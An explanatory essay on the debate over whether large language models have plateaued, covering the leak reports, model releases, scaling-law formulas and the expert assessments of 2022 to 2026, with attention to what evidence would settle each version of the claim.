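# Have large language models reached a plateau? The evidence, and what belief in a "wall" does to forecasts and near-future fiction

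## What counts as a plateau, and what the Singularity is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. Each company has released a series of stronger models since 2022, and critics, reporters and some researchers have periodically announced that this progress is ending and that language models have "hit a wall" or reached a plateau. People often mean different things by these words. Some mean a quantity that engineers track during training, others the price of the next model, and others how much an office gains from using the software. Evidence that settles one of these disputes may not bear on the others, so it helps to know first how developers build a model and what they measure.

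### How developers make and measure a language model

In pre-training, the first stage of building a large language model, the developer cuts a very large body of text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probabilities it gives the correct tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of a finished model's intelligence comes from pre-training and that the other techniques mainly harness it.

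Loss measures the error in this guessing, and lower is better. It is the average of −ln p over all the tokens of a text that the developer kept out of training, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would score 0. OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and under 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 40% and then past 45%.

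After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer shapes it for tasks by showing it examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to correct results. The *International AI Safety Report* says that developers' improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

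Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it is answering. It grows when the developer lets the model reason at length before it replies, usually by writing out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought"). Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who told a conference in October 2024 that twenty seconds of thinking per hand improved a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a favorable example, and the program was not a language model. But the method carried over to language models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its use as widespread among developers.

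Loss measures only what pre-training achieved. To measure what the finished model can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the strongest models all score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, which is called benchmark saturation. Its replacement uses a different scale, so the scores can't be plotted as one long trend. Two measures are meant to address this problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Neither measure is the same as usefulness. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language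 models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

### Four claims under one word

The reports that Platformer gathered in November 2024 concerned, among others, an OpenAI model with the code name Orion. It was better than its predecessors, but by much less than GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3. Platformer's headline had a wall in it, and the article underneath concluded that the development of more powerful systems was still accelerating. There is no contradiction, because at least four claims go by the name:

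1. Loss no longer falls, whatever goes into pre-training.
2. Loss still falls, but each equal gain costs far more than the last.
3. New models no longer do tasks that older models could not do.
4. New models do more, but users and the economy gain little from it.

To confirm that loss has stopped falling, a developer would need several successively larger pre-training runs that show no improvement when scored on the same unseen text, split into tokens the same way. A clear fall under those conditions would refute the claim. Outsiders had little evidence until November 2026, when OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a held-out sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February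 2026, roughly seven times as fast. On these numbers, the claim that loss has stopped falling was nearly true of OpenAI's models for some three years, but far from true after the break.

The numbers deserve some suspicion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the score by itself.

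Even if the flat stretch was real, it coincided with some of the fastest growth in what models could do. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The gains came from post-training and longer reasoning, which don't affect the base model's loss. OpenAI concedes that its metric has this weakness. Mint's *Explained* includes it in a list of the metric's weaknesses, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning raises ability drastically without lowering loss at all. The list also includes an unknown floor. Loss cannot reach zero because no text is wholly predictable, and OpenAI expects the curve to flatten near the floor while ever smaller falls in loss bring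 larger leaps in ability. If that expectation is right, even a confirmed plateau in loss would be weak evidence of a plateau in anything else.

The claim about cost is harder to pin down because a mild form of it has always been true. The scaling laws, which are formulas relating loss to computation, already imply that each equal gain requires multiplying the spending. If one reduction in loss costs $100 million, the next of the same size $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion, a finance director could fairly speak of a wall even though loss is falling on schedule. The stronger claim is worth testing: that the price of a fixed gain has risen by more than better methods can save, and beyond what anyone will pay. Records of what each step cost would confirm or refute it. Cotra and Denain's loss figures cannot, because they show loss by release date, not by spending.

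Scaling can run into limits while AI capability keeps accelerating, because the limits concern what goes into the models and capability is what they can do. Two Stanford projects reported these trends in 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the takeaways from the expert panel that Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI convenes every five years. The panel found that scaling was running into limits of data and computation, but it also called the pace of development over the past five years unprecedented. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* summarizes that year's Stanford AI Index as showing that AI capability is accelerating rather than levelling off.

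Evidence that new models no longer do more tasks would require several developers to spend more and release successive models that all fail where the old ones failed. The tests would also need room for higher scores, since flat scores near 100% prove nothing. The evidence up to 2026 instead points to continued improvement. The best score on the Capabilities Index rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026 in Epoch AI's table, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. That ability is growing is much more certain than how fast. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but Lee notes that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

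The remaining claim is that users and the economy gain little. Someone who holds this view should expect test scores to rise for years while hours saved, output per worker and the returns of firms that buy AI stay flat. A rise in those figures would refute the claim if it could be traced to AI. So far the evidence is mixed, partly because "gain" has more than one meaning. The Stanford panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way." Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, gives the panel's reason, which is that the effect appears neither in macroeconomic data nor in companies' returns. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers got $172 billion a year of value from generative AI by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. This is consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Most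 of the tools are free or nearly free, so consumers can receive a large surplus while companies see poor returns.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam accepts that models are impressive and improving. But he argues, from data OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, that models handle far shorter tasks in real, messy research than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, a benchmark can accurately measure models' growing ability on its own tasks and still mislead a manager deciding which work to give them.

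Value could also keep growing after ability stopped improving, because firms would go on learning to use existing models and developers would save the cost of training new ones. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a review of the sector in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that only 27% of this went on serving the use that brings in revenue. The rest went on training, research and free users, among other things. The review concludes that slower development might please shareholders.

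### Plateau and slowdown

A plateau is a state in which the best models stop getting better at tasks, whatever anyone spends. A slowdown is a fall in the rate of improvement while improvement continues. Here are two invented series of yearly scores, on a test with no maximum:

| Year | Progress stops | Gains halve each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 72 | 64 |
| 3 | 72 | 68 |
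| 4 | 72 | 70 |
| 5 | 72 | 71 |

The middle column reaches a plateau in year 2. The right-hand column never does, because each year's model beats the last, by 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1 point. By year 5, however, the two scores are only one point apart. If the test has an error of two points either way, an observer who looks only at recent results cannot tell which column they come from.

If gains halve each year, the score also has a ceiling. However long the right-hand series runs, its gains add up to less than 32, so the score never passes 72. The series looks like the upper part of an S-curve (or sigmoid), which seems exponential at first and then levels off. A gentler slowdown may have no ceiling. If the gain in year n is 16 divided by n, the series goes 56, 64, 69.3, 73.3, 76.5 and eventually passes any score, though each further point takes longer. The two series are identical for the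 first two years, so it is hard to call the top of a curve early, because the first signs of a slowdown are compatible with either a limit just ahead or no limit.

Whether progress appears to slow also depends on the scale used to measure it. If four successive models perform single steps correctly 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% of the time, each gain in accuracy is half the previous one, so a chart of scores shows a slowdown. But the error rate also halves each time. If a long task consists of many such steps, each failing independently, the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time rises from about 3 to 7, 14 and 27, roughly doubling with each version. A chart of task length would therefore show exponential growth for the same four models, and both charts would be accurate.

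A pause is also different from a plateau. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, while it and OpenAI were proposing to slow the development of the most advanced systems for safety reasons. A gap in releases caused by such a decision isn't evidence of a plateau, even though it will look flat on any chart, because nobody tried to improve the models and failed.

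### The Singularity and AGI

The debate about a wall is heated largely because of what some people expect if there is none. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented the best-known version of that expectation at a symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that minds greater than ours would drive progress much faster than we do, and that this progress would include making still greater minds, on a still shorter time scale. He took the second idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had called the result an "intelligence explosion".

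AI was only one of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence. Computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and machines might become close enough to make the people superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain. The computer-based routes depended on better hardware, and because hardware was improving steadily, he concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been making the same forecast for thirty years, so he also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

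Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people had not managed to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have very powerful machines but no runaway, which he thought might look like both a golden age and an end of progress. The automation he had in mind is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. METR looked for it inside Anthropic in 2026. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the difference. This acceleration at one company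 is far short of the event Vinge described.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than the Singularity. It means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but forecasters draw the line in different places, so a date for AGI means little without the definition behind it. Second Thoughts, for example, defines it as AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. AGI in that sense might arrive without a Singularity if machines as capable as people could not make much better ones. Vinge insisted on this difference, writing that without superhuman intelligence there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

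Any date a forecaster gives for AGI or the Singularity depends on a guess about how long present trends will last. Novelists who set a story a few years ahead have to make the same guess to decide what the machines in it can do, and their readers will soon be able to check it.

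## How the claims of a wall were made, from 2022 to 2026

The slogan comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data that underlies every large language model. In March 2022 the magazine *Nautilus* published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Marcus argued that such networks do well where a rough answer is good enough, as in labeling holiday photos, but are unsafe where a mistake could do serious harm, as in reading medical scans. He thought bigger models would not fix this. He argued that the scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding, and that they described how well a model predicts words, which he considered a poor stand-in for understanding. He wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI research.

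Marcus had no inside information and argued from public failures. His title suggested that progress would stop, but in the essay he argued that models of this kind would not become reliable, general intelligences just by growing, which could be true even if they improved every year. OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from a description, a month after the essay, then ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. All were clear advances, which contradicted the title but did not settle his claim. The language models still invented facts, as Marcus had said they would. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ridiculed the essay at the time, as Marcus recalls in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*.

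Other doubters soon made narrower predictions. Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* reports that Bill Gates said in late 2023 that he expected GPT-4's successor to disappoint. That December the journalist Timothy Lee noticed that, by Google's own scores, its forthcoming Gemini Ultra was only slightly ahead of GPT-4. He guessed that developers were getting diminishing returns from making conventional language models larger, and that further progress might need significant changes to how models handle long inputs and abstract reasoning. Lee repeated the guess eleven months later in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* By then OpenAI had gone more than 18 months without releasing a GPT-5.

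### The reports of November 2024

Within five days that November, three news organizations reported trouble at the leading developers.

| Date | Outlet | What its reporters wrote | Who told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9 | The Information | OpenAI's Orion beats earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 beat GPT-3, and may be no better at coding | Unnamed OpenAI employees |
| November 11 | Reuters | Several developers face delays and poor results in trying to beat GPT-4 | Three unnamed people, and Ilya Sutskever by name |
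| November 13 | Bloomberg | Orion missed OpenAI's target, the next Gemini is below Google's expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus is late | Two unnamed people on Orion, three on Gemini, two on Opus |

On a close reading, these claims are about cost. The clearest example is the passage on Anthropic in Bloomberg's article, which TechCentral, a South African news site, carried in full. One person told the reporters that 3.5 Opus did better on evaluations than the older Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run. Two people blamed Orion's weakness at coding partly on a shortage of code to train on. Nobody in the article claimed that larger models had stopped improving.

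There are reasons to discount the reports a little. The same few employees may have talked to more than one outlet, so the three articles may not be independent. The outlets' sources also made different comparisons. The Information's compared Orion's advance with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Bloomberg's compared it with the smaller jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which makes Bloomberg's report the more damaging one. Disappointment also depends on expectations, and Altman had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model, according to a passage from The Information that Platformer quotes. OpenAI was also still post-training Orion, so the employees were judging an unfinished product.

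But people who work for a company, and often own part of it, have little to gain from telling reporters that its next product is disappointing. The companies also did not dispute the details. OpenAI declined to comment, and a Google DeepMind spokesman said the company was pleased with Gemini's progress. Anthropic had removed the words "coming soon" from its description of 3.5 Opus, which a spokesman told Bloomberg was a marketing decision to show only models that customers could use.

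Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and the reason is still in dispute. Some unnamed sources said that the model fell short. In December 2024 the newsletter SemiAnalysis, also relying on unnamed sources, claimed that it had turned out well and that Anthropic had kept it back to help train the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was the only named source and had a commercial interest, wrote the next month that no larger model had played any part in training Sonnet.

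Sutskever was the one insider who put his name to the story. He had co-founded OpenAI, been among the strongest believers in scaling, and left in May 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. The most widely repeated sentence, that results from scaling up pre-training "have plateaued", is the Reuters reporters' paraphrase. In their direct quotes, Sutskever called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and added that scaling the right thing now mattered more than ever. This advice to scale something else also suited him, since his new company had far less money than OpenAI and would do better competing on ideas than on spending.

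### From pre-training to "AI"

Within days, a finding about one stage of training had become a worry about the whole technology. The Axios article opens with fears that the "generative AI revolution" might "plateau out", but later describes OpenAI's o1, a model that improves its answers by spending longer on them, as one way around the problem. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". Marcus claimed vindication, in what Axios called a victory lap.

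By December some accounts omitted the qualifications. In Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?*, the education writer Nick Potkalitsky took Orion's modest gains as a sign of a "moment of technological plateau" for the industry. He quoted the investor Ben Horowitz, who had complained that more computing power was not bringing "the intelligent improvements at all". Potkalitsky discussed o1 but dismissed its gains as optimization "rather than fundamental advances in the model's capabilities". By that definition, no improvement from longer reasoning could count against a plateau. Bloomberg had reported that Amodei expected the cost of training a leading model to reach $100 billion "in the coming years", but Potkalitsky's essay gave the date as the following year.

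The denials also blurred this distinction. OpenAI had refused to comment on the reports, but Altman then posted "There is no wall" on X. He was right if he meant that OpenAI's models would keep improving, but the reporters had not claimed otherwise. If he meant that scale alone still worked as well as ever, his own employees disagreed. Orion was also hard to reconcile with what he had written two months earlier in his essay *The Intelligence Age*, that AI gets predictably better with more computation and data, "to a shocking degree of precision".

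Amodei was more careful, saying on a podcast that week that scaling laws are "empirical regularities" and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain they would. Platformer quotes him admitting that only induction supports expecting the next two years to be like the last ten. Anthropic was reportedly trying to raise billions of dollars at the time, which is a reason to discount his optimism. Platformer's writer, Casey Newton, still gives it some credit because Anthropic takes the dangers of AI seriously enough that many of its staff might welcome a slowdown, and he suspects they would say so.

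In his article, by contrast, Lee claimed only what the evidence supported. He predicted that developers would keep being disappointed as they enlarged models built on the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models use. The next releases could show whether he was right.

### Sutskever at NeurIPS, and o3

Sutskever gave his reasons in December 2024 at NeurIPS, the largest annual conference on machine learning. He said that pre-training as the audience knew it would end. Computing power keeps growing through better chips and bigger data centers, but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI. Anyone could examine this argument without trusting an unnamed employee. Sutskever still saw possible ways for AI to improve: agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps),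 artificially generated data and longer computation when answering. He also speculated about superintelligence.

A week later OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorization, o3 scored 87.5% at its most expensive setting, while GPT-4o had scored about 5%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason, and let it compute for a long time on each puzzle. The result showed that new models could do more than old ones, and it was hard to reconcile with Potkalitsky's view that such methods were fancy tweaks. It did not contradict Sutskever's argument about text, since o3's gains did not come from more text.

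### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4

In February 2025 Altman confirmed that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, its last model without a built-in chain of thought. It came out at the end of the month and cost developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. Altman described it as giant and expensive and warned that it would not win on benchmarks. Many users liked its writing and found it more knowledgeable. In OpenAI's launch figures it beat GPT-4o on both coding tests. Against o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, it lost on SWE-bench Verified, by 38% to 61%, but won on SWE-Lancer Diamond, by about 33% to 11%. OpenAI ended developers' access to it that July.

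Orion was much as the reporters had described. It was better than its predecessors, but by less than OpenAI had hoped and at a price few customers would pay. Bloomberg's source also correctly predicted a release early in the new year. The employee quoted by The Information was too gloomy about coding if they were comparing Orion with GPT-4o. Whether Orion coded better than the newer reasoning models depended on the test.

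GPT-4.5 is also weaker evidence of a wall than its reception suggested. OpenAI had already released reasoning models, so customers compared GPT-4.5, a larger model that answered at once, with smaller models that worked through a problem first. The smaller models were likely to look better on mathematics and many programming problems. A fair test of pre-training would compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4, neither of which was trained to reason at length, but few customers had any reason to make that comparison.

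Meta's Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and did worse. Users found the two released models, Scout and Maverick, weaker than Meta's figures had led them to expect. The version of Maverick that ranked high on a popular leaderboard turned out to be an experimental one, tuned for conversation, and not the one people could download. Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, then postponed it and never released it. These events fit Lee's prediction of further disappointment, but Llama 4 is weak evidence about language models in general, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro only days earlier to a warm reception. Both companies used the same basic design, so the most likely explanation for Llama 4's failure is something Meta did.

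### GPT-5 and the second wave

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of speculation. Altman compared using it to talking with an expert who holds a doctorate. The software that sent each question to a faster or slower version of the model broke down on the first day, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users who were attached to it protested until the company restored it for paying customers.

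Five days after the launch, the *New Yorker* published *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* by the computer scientist Cal Newport. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his account, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and when larger pre-training runs stopped producing better cars, the industry turned to tuning the ones it had. Newport interviewed skeptics, including Marcus, and concluded that the public should take their more modest expectations seriously. The reporters of 2024 had worked from leaks, while Newport relied on their reports, the reception of GPT-5 and an argument about where the gains had been coming from.

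He was right that the method had changed. But that change doesn't mean tuning must yield less than building, and o3 was already some evidence that it need not. GPT-5 was also a poor test of larger pre-training, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

Marcus had a simpler argument, which Dubach summarizes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Anyone could see the leaps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 without a benchmark, but it took careful measurement to see that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4. Marcus considers this a textbook case of diminishing returns. That is a fair description of how the launch felt, but OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between, so people who used ChatGPT every week had already seen most of the improvement and were comparing GPT-5 with a model four months old. Someone who asks for recipes and polite emails also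 got good answers from GPT-4 and has no way of noticing that its successor is better at a long programming job. For that user the gains have stopped. This supports the claim that people get little from new models, but it is much weaker evidence that those models can do no more than earlier ones.

### November 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. Both did better than their predecessors on most leading tests, and programmers in particular saw Opus 4.5 as a large improvement. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote on X that Gemini 3's gains came from better pre-training as well as better post-training, that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any his team had seen, and that there were no walls in sight. This contradicted both Newport's account and Lee's prediction. But Vinyals was an executive writing on the day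 of a product launch, and Google published no loss figures that would let others check his claims. Readers who distrusted Altman's denial a year earlier have the same reason to distrust this one, although Vinyals had a finished model to point to.

The day after Opus 4.5 appeared, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field was back in an "age of research". Many listeners heard another announcement of a wall. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him describing an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and then a second age of research "just with big computers". A year earlier he had told Reuters that the age of scaling was the 2010s, the years he now assigned to research. The labels are a way of telling researchers where to look next, and they don't give a date for the end of progress. Within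 days Sutskever clarified in a post that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

His view is close to the one Marcus held in 2022. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, holds a similar view and said before leaving the company that scaling language models would not produce human-level AI. All three can be right even if every new model beats the last. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and described skepticism about scaling as a hunch that so crude a method could not create superintelligence. Both sides also have money at stake. LeCun has founded AMI Labs to build models that learn how the physical world works. Sutskever needs investors to believe that an unproven idea can beat a larger data center, while a developer raising money for the next giant training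 run needs them to believe that the larger data center is the better bet.

### The claims of 2026

In a 2026 post, Marcus argued that Altman had retreated from his claim, fourteen months earlier, to know how to build AGI (which dates the post to about March). Marcus quoted a talk in which Altman bet that researchers would find a new architecture that improved on transformers as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs, the networks that processed language before 2017. Marcus connected this with Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right" and with a delay to Meta's latest model, and concluded that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling.

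The transcription has several ellipses and doesn't support so strong a reading. In the words Marcus quotes, Altman predicts that a better design exists, but he doesn't say that the present one has stopped improving or that AGI depends on replacing it. Marcus also quotes Altman's January 2025 essay inaccurately, as "We now know how to build AGI". The essay says "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", which is a slightly weaker claim. The problems the other two executives described, a badly built company and a late model, can have causes unrelated to scaling. OpenAI's loss figures, which the company published in November 2026, are evidence against a wall. They show pre-training speeding up sharply from February 2026, at about the time Altman was speaking.

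In June the technology critic Ed Zitron published *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026). Despite the bold title, he argues from money and hardly at all from what models can do. He writes that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. By his count, Anthropic alone has promised about $375 billion to suppliers of computing, and to pay for it the company must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029. He also estimates that 190 gigawatts of planned data centers would cost $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, citing a price of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt from the head of the chip maker Nvidia. At that price they would cost $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion, so his error understates his case.

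Zitron's claim is one of those about cost and economic return, so no model release can refute it. If lenders refuse to finance the data centers, he will have been right about the business even if the models kept improving. He too has something to sell, as the article opens with an advertisement for his paid newsletter, which offers subscribers a guide to the AI bubble.

His title would have seemed hard to reconcile with that autumn's news if it was read as a claim about ability. OpenAI released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google released Gemini Neon. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check line by line. It also mentions a steep fall in the stock market that month. New proofs and a market fall can easily coincide, because share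 prices don't directly measure what models can do.

By then the more careful skeptics had changed their argument. Naam, writing in November, accepts that models are improving but disputes the forecasts. He points out that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Company records of this kind are better evidence than an anonymous employee's disappointment, though Anthropic has not released comparable data.

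The two Stanford reports of 2026 show how much a headline can depend on who writes it. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* summarized April's AI Index as "AI isn't plateauing." Constantin (2026) covered the November report from the panel of the One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) under the headline *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The same institute runs both projects, and the Index began as an offshoot of AI100, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The institute's summary of the AI100 report, on the page of Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), describes a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". Someone who saw only that line would get the opposite idea of the report from someone who saw only Constantin's headline.

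According to the twelve takeaways that Smith reprints, the panel thinks the limits on scaling are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". Constantin adds that new high-quality data is running short and that computation for the largest models costs too much. Bloomberg's sources had made much the same claim about cost two years before. The panel expects developers to get around these limits with cleverer algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It evidently did not believe in a plateau, since it warns in the last takeaway that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did.

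The panel's report is a different kind of evidence from a leak or a launch-day post, because its twelve members, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, put their names to it and had no model to promote. Not all of them are neutral on the question, though. Dubach reports that Sara Hooker, for example, has argued that scaling laws do little to predict which new abilities will appear. Panels like this also assess other people's findings, so their agreement adds no new measurements. Their reports date quickly too, and this panel wrote that its own would be "out of date by the time you read it".

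On pre-training, that came true within weeks, when OpenAI published its loss figures. They show an acceleration, which makes it hard to maintain that pre-training can bring little further improvement, at least at OpenAI. The acceleration does not refute the panel, because better methods could have produced it while data and computation stayed scarce. thezvi reports that OpenAI has called on other developers to publish the same measurements. If Google and Anthropic agree, outsiders will be able to check the next rumor of a disappointing training run against the published figures.

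## What scaling laws predict, and whether the inputs can keep growing

Bloomberg's sources in 2024 and the AI100 panel in 2026 complained about the cost of better models. Researchers had been using scaling laws to estimate that cost since 2020. A developer trains many small models, fits a curve to their losses, and extends it to predict the loss of a larger model that is too expensive to train more than once.

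### The formula and its predecessor

The best-known law comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The team estimated the other five values from its training runs. E = 1.69 is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The exponents α and β determine how fast each of these extra losses shrinks as N or D grows. All five constants depend on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so OpenAI's losses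 of under 0.8 on its own code do not contradict a floor of 1.69.

DeepMind spent about the same amount of computation on two large models, Gopher and Chinchilla, but divided it differently. Putting their sizes into the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Extra from limited size | Extra from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
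| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

About five-sixths of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla performed better with a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much training text.

DeepMind had built Gopher in line with earlier advice from OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted simpler curves with no floor. Loss falls as N^−0.076 when only model size, N, is limited, as D^−0.095 when only the amount of text, D, is limited, and as C^−0.050 when computation, C, is limited but put to its best use. The paper concluded that most extra computation should go into a larger model. In Hoffmann and colleagues' summary, this meant that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much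 text. Hoffmann's group found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their results work out at roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had about 1.7. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's was equivalent to having 1.75 times the computation for a model the size of GPT-2, and 4 times for one the size of Google's PaLM.

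Hoffmann's group blamed the disagreement partly on how Kaplan's group had lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) during training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reran the experiments and found that this hardly mattered. A larger cause was how Kaplan's group counted parameters, according to Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). Kaplan's group left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. These make up much of a small model, like the ones Kaplan's group trained, but almost none of a large one. Pearce and Song used the Hoffmann formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan's group had used, and left out the same parameters. Optimal model size then grew as computation to the power 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The two sets of experiments were therefore compatible,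 but the industry had spent two years training oversized models by extrapolating from small ones.

### What it costs to halve the loss

Diminishing returns were part of these laws from the start. Kaplan and colleagues, who included Dario Amodei, wrote that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and that the trends must eventually level off. They estimated that their predictions would break down at about 10,000 petaflop-days of computation, give or take a factor of ten. Their recipe increased the training text so slowly that, beyond this point, the loss predicted from computation would be lower than the loss predicted from the amount of text. Chinchilla used about 6,800 petaflop-days. But Hoffmann's recipe adds text much faster, which removes most of the conflict, so the predicted breakdown was largely a product of Kaplan's recipe.

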